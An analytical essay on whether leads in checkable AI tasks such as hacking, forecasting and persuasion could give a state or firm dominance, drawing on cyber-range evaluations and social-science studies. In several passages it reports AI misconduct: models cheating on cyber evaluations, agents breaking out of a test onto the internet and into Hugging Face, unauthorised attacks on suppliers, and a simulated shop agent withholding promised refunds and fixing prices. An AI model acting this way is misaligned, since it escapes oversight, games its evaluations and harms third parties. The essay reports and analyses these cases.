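A lead in checkable tasks can make a firm very profitable. Medallion made large profits this way with a small staff and limited capital. The laboratories have enough customers to do the same on a much larger scale if they can cut their costs.

Economic dominance is harder to reach, because the firm has to turn a lead of a few months into something rivals can't copy. It could use its profits to reserve most of the next two years' supply of high-bandwidth memory, which would preserve its advantage after rivals matched its model. But suppliers would rather not depend on one buyer, governments might object, and negotiating such a deal is far from a checkable task.

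The effect on a whole economy depends on how much of it AI can improve. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at one half, unlimited productivity in software alone would make the country about 2% richer. If AI made productivity unlimited in a tenth of all tasks over ten years, output would rise by 11%, adding about one percentage point a year to growth. Rich countries would greatly welcome that, but it is well below the limit of 10% a year that Hilton set for world growth. Even the case where output doubles would mean growth of 7% a year for a decade.

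Faster growth requires automating most of the other tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. When he and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

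In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic of their model puts growth in their fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. The critic expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than they assume. They disagree mainly about how soon AI will do everything besides code and proofs, and improvements in those two areas alone can't settle that.

A country also gains an advantage over its rivals only if they don't get the same benefits. American laboratories earn part of their revenue abroad, and every foreign firm that buys their tools becomes more productive. The United States could restrict those sales to keep the gain at home, but its laboratories would then have less money for chips, and foreign customers would have more reason to pay for Chinese models.

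## Cyber operations and military power

A state that keeps its best AI from foreign customers gives up revenue but might gain a military advantage. Cyber operations, which involve spying on, disrupting or taking over another side's computers, are the checkable domain closest to the use of military force. A state with a model that can break into a rival's networks could read the rival's war plans or cut its communications without first having to manufacture anything.

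### Why a computer can score an attack

An attempt to break into a computer usually has a clear outcome. A tester can hide a secret on the target that only a successful intruder could read, and a program can check in seconds whether the model has reported it. The tester can also run many copies of the target at once and reset them after each attempt. If the attack has many steps, the program can count how many the model completed, so even a failed attempt earns partial credit. Hacking therefore comes close to meeting all of Wei's conditions for a task that is easy to train on.

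The score leaves out much of what an attacker cares about, such as whether anyone noticed, how long the access would last and whether losing that computer would hurt the enemy. It can also be wrong if the model cheated, and in July 2026 Britain's AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

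AISI then received a later version of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

Both of these networks were much easier targets than a well-run company's network. They contained deliberately planted weaknesses and had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

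Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range has modern security controls and no planted route in. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
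|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models were told to take control of the network's research section, but not how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. In April, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had said that new models were "not finding new attacks" (Clarke, *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*). That judgement now looks out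 of date, at least for simulations.

Zero Energy still differs from a defended network. It had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no AI watching for intruders. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the network may be more secure than many real ones.

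### How fast the ability grows

AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, much as METR does for software tasks, but requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. The length would multiply by 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

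AISI can't say whether these two models mark a new trend, because its test has too few hard tasks left. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

More computing power helps a model get further through an attack it cannot yet finish. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt adds roughly the same number of completed steps on AISI's first two ranges, with no sign of levelling off.

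On Zero Energy, success depended far more on the attacker's model than on budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429, so a small criminal gang could afford either. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier the same year, never solved the range on the budget AISI allowed. A state with ten times its rival's computing power would gain no advantage on this range if both had GPT-6.2 Astra.

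### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
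- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

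This is strong evidence about individual programs, which an attacker can study indefinitely on its own computers, but weaker evidence about defended organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating, succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on an internal OpenAI test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

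### What would make a cyber lead decisive

A state could use a cyber lead to win a war only if its attacks reached enough of the enemy's systems, worked when needed, kept working after the enemy noticed, and had effects that commanders could predict. Against a nuclear power, the attacks would also have to reach forces that are mostly off public networks.

Cost would not prevent a state from attacking very widely. At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million. It is unclear whether a model that takes over one simulated network could take over 10,000 different real ones. Most organisations now depend on cloud services, which the simulated network, Zero Energy, lacks. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Break-ins on that scale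 would be a serious problem for a country, but its armed forces could still fight.

Success in all 12 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. A military plan may need many attacks to work at once. If an attacker has a 95% chance against each of 20 independent networks, its chance of taking all 20 is only 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%. Unlike a failure in simulation, which wastes only some computing power, a failed real attack can alert the other 19 targets.

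*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits for undisclosed software flaws and found that they stayed usable for 6.9 years on average. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. If AI made these independent discoveries ten times as frequent, about 44% would be disclosed in a year. A state with the best model might therefore find more flaws but have less time to use each one.

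Using a flaw also tends to reveal it. When Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers switched it back on by hand within about six hours. Such an attack would do the most damage if troops were ready to act during the outage, so its value depends on military forces, which are outside the checkable domain.

The effects of a cyberattack are hard to control. In 2017 Russia's military released a destructive program, NotPetya, against Ukrainian companies. It spread around the world, caused about $10 billion of damage by a US government estimate, and hit companies in Russia too.

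Attacks by AI agents may be even less predictable. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*.

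Tests give conflicting results on whether newer models are easier to keep within limits. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A commander would need to know how a model behaves on an enemy's network, which neither test measures.

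### Nuclear forces

Evidence about AI cyberattacks is weakest for nuclear command systems, where it matters most for judging whether an actor could gain a decisive advantage. No published test involves such a system, and states take care to make theirs hard to reach. One American system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if the government has been destroyed.

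Disconnecting a network from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control network had no internet connection. Somebody probably carried it in on a USB stick. Its developers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, which they could not have learned by searching for flaws in software.

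An attack on nuclear forces has to be almost perfect. If a rival has 300 warheads and the attack disables 95% of them, the remaining 15 could destroy 15 cities. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery, and it couldn't reliably tell whether the attack worked until the war had begun.

### The same search finds flaws to repair

A defender can run the same models on its own systems. Two British government pilots have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. When AISI used several leading models to check its own research platform, each found something worth fixing.

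Defenders have some advantages in this search. They can read their own source code, which attackers may not have. They can also look for flaws before they release a program, when fixing one takes little work and reveals nothing to attackers. A government could go further and formally verify its most important programs.

AI companies have added to this advantage by giving defenders their best models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to large technology and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that maintain critical software (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*). OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders.

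Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers do, and each month of searching finds 30% of the remaining flaws that the model can find. By the time attackers get the same model, defenders have found 66% of the flaws it can find. Attackers can then look for the other 34%, along with any flaws that defenders found but haven't fixed. The head start is worth much less if defenders take six months to install the repairs.

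Restrictions also slow defenders who aren't on the list. OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on GPT-6.2 Astra hinder some legitimate research. Governments can also use access to put pressure on other countries. According to TechRadar, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testers had finished. Britain has since negotiated continued pre-release access, but a less favoured country might have to defend itself with older models.

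### Discovery, patching and old equipment

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting in secret. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry program used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's review of 337 incidents from the past year found that even intruders with links to foreign states still often used flaws that already had fixes.

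Suppose that attackers learn of λ serious flaws per month in the software a network uses, either by searching or by studying published fixes. The network removes each flaw after T months on average. It also has old equipment with an average of U flaws that nobody will ever fix. At a typical moment, the average number of usable flaws is

E = λT + U

If flaws arise independently, the chance that an attacker has at least one way in is 1 − e^(−E). The numbers in the table are invented.

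| Situation | λ per month | T in months | U | Chance of a way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| The same, with patches in three days | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 18% |
| The same, with some old equipment | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 70% |

Patching flaws ten times as fast exactly cancels a tenfold rise in their discovery, but it doesn't protect old equipment, which soon becomes the main weakness. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't maintain.

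The formula leaves out two things that help defenders. A single entry point seldom gives an attacker control of the whole network, especially if someone is monitoring it. And a program contains a limited number of flaws, so λ should eventually fall if developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones. AI that writes a lot of new code could keep λ from falling, unless it also writes safer code.

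Armed forces have more trouble patching software than most companies do, because they keep ships and aircraft for decades and may have to test a change thoroughly before a crew can rely on it. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found serious cyber flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they examined between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took control of it in a day. Even a state with the best cyber attackers could have weapons that are easy to hack.

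Chan and colleagues point out that in largely digital fields, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. That seems right for software that updates automatically. Defence is much less likely to keep pace at a power station or on a warship, where an attack may take hours and a repair may have to wait until somebody can switch the equipment off.

### Can a modest lead decide a conflict?

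Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The Zero Energy results show how that might begin. GPT-5.6 Sol never gained access, while GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, gained complete control every time.

But it happened in a single simulation with no defenders, and rivals may not be far behind. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, which fits the lag of several months seen in earlier comparisons. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields that favour defence could make the world more stable.

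Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND discuss a similar scenario in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a "splendid first cyber strike" that would disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyber attacks. They argue that governments should prepare for the possibility of such a wonder weapon. They also point out that new technology has rarely produced one, and that a gradual shift in power usually depends on how well institutions adopt what they invent.

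Even a cyber strike that worked perfectly in this sense would leave the opponent's missiles and submarines intact. It could still matter a great deal in a limited war, for example by delaying the opponent's response for a few days while troops seize an island. The opponent might not accept the loss afterward.

A lead can be dangerous before it becomes decisive. Chan and colleagues think rivals might make threats or take pre-emptive action if they expect to fall hopelessly behind. In a simple model, a government believes it will suffer a loss L with probability p unless it launches a strike, which is sure to prevent the loss. The government gains from striking if the consequences of the strike are less bad for it than pL. If p is 10%, striking is worthwhile only if the loss is more than ten times as bad as those consequences.

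Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would probably fail that test, because the retaliation could be as bad as the defeat. Covert sabotage is much less risky, so even a small fear of defeat could justify it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with espionage and cyber attacks and moving to physical strikes if necessary.

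Mistakes by AI agents make cyber operations more dangerous. In 2018 James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state that attacks them to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. An AI agent that strays from its assigned target into such a system could cause the same alarm, even though no one ordered it to go there.

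### Armies that adopt better than they invent

Other scholars doubt that invention decides who becomes powerful. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the advantage goes to states that can afford an innovation and reorganise their forces around it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades its air force controlled the navy's planes. By 1941 Japan could send six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor.

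Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks technologies with many uses, such as electricity, bring the most power to countries that spread them widely across their economies. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and used new machinery across more industries. By this reasoning, a country with the best AI laboratory could fall behind one whose companies and army used slightly worse AI everywhere.

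Adopting AI for hacking may require less reorganisation than adopting aircraft carriers did. An intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks could add a better model within weeks and would know how to use the access it gained. But in Horowitz's theory, innovations that are cheap and easy to adopt spread quickly, so the leader's advantage may be brief. Once a rival's agency had a comparable model, it could start using the model just as easily.

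To use that access in a war, planners also have to choose targets, decide when to reveal a secret route into a network, and have forces ready when the attack takes effect. The leader could keep an advantage in this work after losing its technical lead.

### Weapons design

Better AI could also help an army by designing weapons. As with drones, a computer can quickly score a simulated wing, warhead or radar, but somebody still has to test whether the simulation is accurate.

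Air combat shows how much work can remain after an AI succeeds in simulation. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. AI pilots first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and a human pilot stayed on board in case something went wrong. Moving from the simulator to a real aircraft took only about two years, but the agency had begun with a proven aircraft. Flight tests in the main development programme for the F-35, a new aircraft, lasted from 2006 to 2018.

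Simulations are most reliable when there are many test results to compare them with. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and relies on supercomputers and data from 1,054 earlier tests to judge whether its warheads still work. A rival with faster computers but few past tests couldn't easily be as confident in its own warheads. The data are also less useful for judging a radically new design than small changes to an old one.

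The results of a field test can also become outdated, because the enemy adapts. Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. According to Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, Russian jamming reduced this to 6% within six weeks. AI could help engineers find a countermeasure quickly if soldiers send back good data from the front, but a large stock of shells that rely on the old guidance would still be hard to replace.

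Manufacturing capacity limits the supply even of weapons that need no new design. The United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025. By then it was making only about 40,000. The shell's design was decades old, and the delay came from building factories and securing enough explosives and machinery.

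## Strategy, people and the physical world

A government with plenty of artillery shells still has to decide whether to fight, which allies to trust and when to accept a settlement. No program can reliably score those decisions, and this is the basis of the strongest argument that a lead in checkable tasks won't bring dominance.

### The argument from scarce practice

The argument has four premises about strategic decisions:

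1. They are rare. A great power may face a serious crisis only a few times in a decade.
2. Their results arrive slowly. A government may need years to learn whether an alliance was worth joining.
3. The results are noisy, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly.
4. Opponents adapt, so a move that worked last time may fail next time.

If all this is true, neither humans nor AIs get much practice at strategy. Suppose one strategist's decisions succeed 55% of the time and another's 50%. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 1,560 decisions from each. An engineer can time two kernels that many times in minutes, but a foreign ministry that makes ten major decisions a year would need 156 years to make that many.

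Search doesn't help much either, because an actor that generates a million plans still has to pick one. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve, and a judge's ratings have a correlation r with true quality. On average, the highest-rated of N plans is then better than a typical plan by

r × m(N)

standard deviations, where m(N) is the average height of the largest of N random draws. It is 3.85 for 10,000 plans and 4.38 for 100,000. With a perfect judge, ten times as many plans add 0.53 standard deviations. With r = 0.1 they add only 0.05, whereas keeping the 10,000 plans and raising r to 0.2 adds 0.39. An actor with a poor judge therefore gains about seven times as much from a slightly better one as from ten times the computing power.

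The argument is sound if r is low and AI can't raise it. Whether AI can judge such things well is partly empirical.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They think people will still be slow to build products with AI methods, and to adopt those products, even if the methods themselves improve very fast.

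Their explanation is mostly about feedback. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Learning what works in economic policy or medicine would require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason. Organisations also rely on much knowledge that nobody has written down.

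Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real tasks. In many others, they think trained people are already near the limit because most of the remaining error comes from chance and cannot be removed. They make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams and have simple software. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their argument applies more directly to business and politics than to war.

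Their doubts about prediction go back to earlier work. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor described how the two of them had found serious errors in the methods behind models said to predict civil wars.

### AI forecasters draw level

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, hundreds of entrants estimate the chances of events over about four months. Recent questions covered the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. An AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 a year earlier.

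The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus therefore also compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The table gives the results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
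|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that it could easily be chance. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

A second comparison is more disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and had made few updates. Good Judgment has a commercial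 interest in the result, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a weakness and planned a new round for the autumn.

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying prediction markets, because some questions come with a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price they were given. The superforecasters hadn't either. A forecast that only matches a public price doesn't help its owner dominate rivals, who can look up the same price.

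So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says events have refuted their claims about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Even if the forecasting prediction holds, the argument from scarce practice is somewhat weaker, because AI went from clearly worse than professionals to about equal in a year even though feedback on forecasts is slow and noisy.

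It is unclear how much better AI could become at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly estimates that when a prediction market gives events a 50% chance and they happen, the best possible forecaster would have given them 54% to 62% on average. These figures come from loose analogies, including one with the lead that chess programs have over grandmasters. A small edge like this is worth a lot to someone who can use it thousands of times. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers. A government deciding once whether to go to war would gain much less from the same edge.

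There is little evidence that computing power determines who forecasts best. Hindustan Times reports that the cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, though all such bots rely on language models that cost far more to train. Adding more forecasters can make a team's forecasts worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best.

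### Slow to check or impossible to check

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and developers have found a way to shorten the wait. They give a bot only the information available before a past event, let it forecast the outcome, and then try again with different instructions. A bot can repeat this exercise as often as its owner likes, unlike a person, who can't forget what happened.

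The danger is that information from the future leaks in. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, from the health-software company Epic, that used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Many strategic questions never get a verdict, however long anyone waits. The table uses the example of a government considering sanctions on another country.

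| Question | When does the answer arrive? | Can an AI practise on past cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the other government fall by June? | In June | Yes, if nothing leaks |
| If we impose sanctions, will it fall? | Only if we impose them | Partly |
| Would the sanctions be the cause? | Never directly | Mainly in simulations |
| Would its fall be good for us? | People may never agree | Hardly |

A minister mostly needs answers to the last three. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions, like the second one, than at ordinary forecasts. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. They are using Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game Civilization, to study causes, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

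Forecasters also do badly when the world stops resembling the past. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. A government planning around AI would have needed forecasts on the subject where the best forecasters were least reliable.

### Out-talking debate champions

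Researchers can measure some aspects of persuasion within minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

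The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance to do well. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table shows, in points on the 100-point scale, how far each group moved people's views compared with the control chat and how much further AI moved them.

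| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

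In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns people acting against their own interests, so this result doesn't refute it. They had already dismissed an earlier test, in which people could give up £20, on the grounds that people often donate willingly.

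AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect was no longer detectable by then. A campaign would have to keep talking to people or hold its conversations just before a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more than persuading each one better, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI.

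An actor that already runs a popular chatbot has many users, can measure which replies change their minds, and decides what its model will argue for. Mass persuasion may therefore become nearly as checkable as advertising. Persuading one foreign leader, who has advisers and reasons to be suspicious, remains much harder to practise.

### Wargames and shops

Games with opponents test the premise about adaptation. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero scored more than twice the average score of its 82 human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. So AI can learn to negotiate with people who adapt, at least when the game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

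Military wargames don't have a complete set of rules or a score that anyone fully trusts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and differed in many individual decisions. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported 21 simulated nuclear crises between three newer AI models. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nobody can say how often a real government should have done so in the same position, so these studies show how the models behave but don't measure how good their judgement is.

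A shop gives clearer feedback because it makes or loses money. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. A later version did better in Anthropic's office, but at the end of the year journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried it in theirs and talked it into giving away most of its stock.

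Models have done better in simulation. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on the shop, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine. Among other things, it promised refunds that it never paid and fixed prices with competitors. The score counted only the money in the bank, but a real owner would also have worried about angry customers and prosecution. These models are old by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

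### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work adds another difficulty, since people with good advice may still lack the manual skill to follow it. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of standard tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

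Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the rate.

The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A later analysis of the combined results suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

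The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026, and little evidence about what an actor with vast computing power could do at any date. Such an actor would hire experienced scientists, who already know how to handle cells and could use AI to choose better experiments. It could also buy robots and run hundreds of experiments at once, though each would still take as long as the cells need to grow.

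### Strategists on the payroll

The evidence so far compares AI with people, but a state or company can use both. A government with a superhuman AI programmer also employs diplomats, generals and engineers, who can supply the judgement the AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI.

This reply considerably weakens the argument from scarce practice. If two rivals have equally good strategists, a technical lead may decide which of them wins, even though strategy is no easier to check. The need for human judgement prevents the leader from dominating only if its own people are too few, too slow or too unskilled to use what the AI gives them.

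People are an adequate complement to AI when the technical work leads to a few large decisions that can wait. A company that uses AI to design a chip chooses the chip's purpose only once in a programme that takes years, and a small group of experienced managers can make that choice. People can also handle treaty negotiations, because the other side needs weeks to reply too.

But when people have to judge each result separately, an actor with more computing power also needs more staff. Suppose an intelligence agency's AI breaks into 1,000 foreign networks a month, and an analyst needs two weeks to work out what each network is for and whether to touch it. The agency needs 500 analysts to keep up, and with ten times the computing power it would need 5,000. Hiring them also makes secrecy harder. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of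 a leak, and a group of 500 is almost certain to have one.

Speed matters when the opponent's AI acts without waiting for human approval. If an officer takes 20 minutes to approve each of 30 steps in a cyberattack, approval adds ten hours to an operation that the AI alone might finish in five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who must approve every action will either start approving without checking or lose to a less careful rival. They prefer monitoring, in which people step in only when something looks wrong. That saves time, but it leaves ordinary decisions to the AI.

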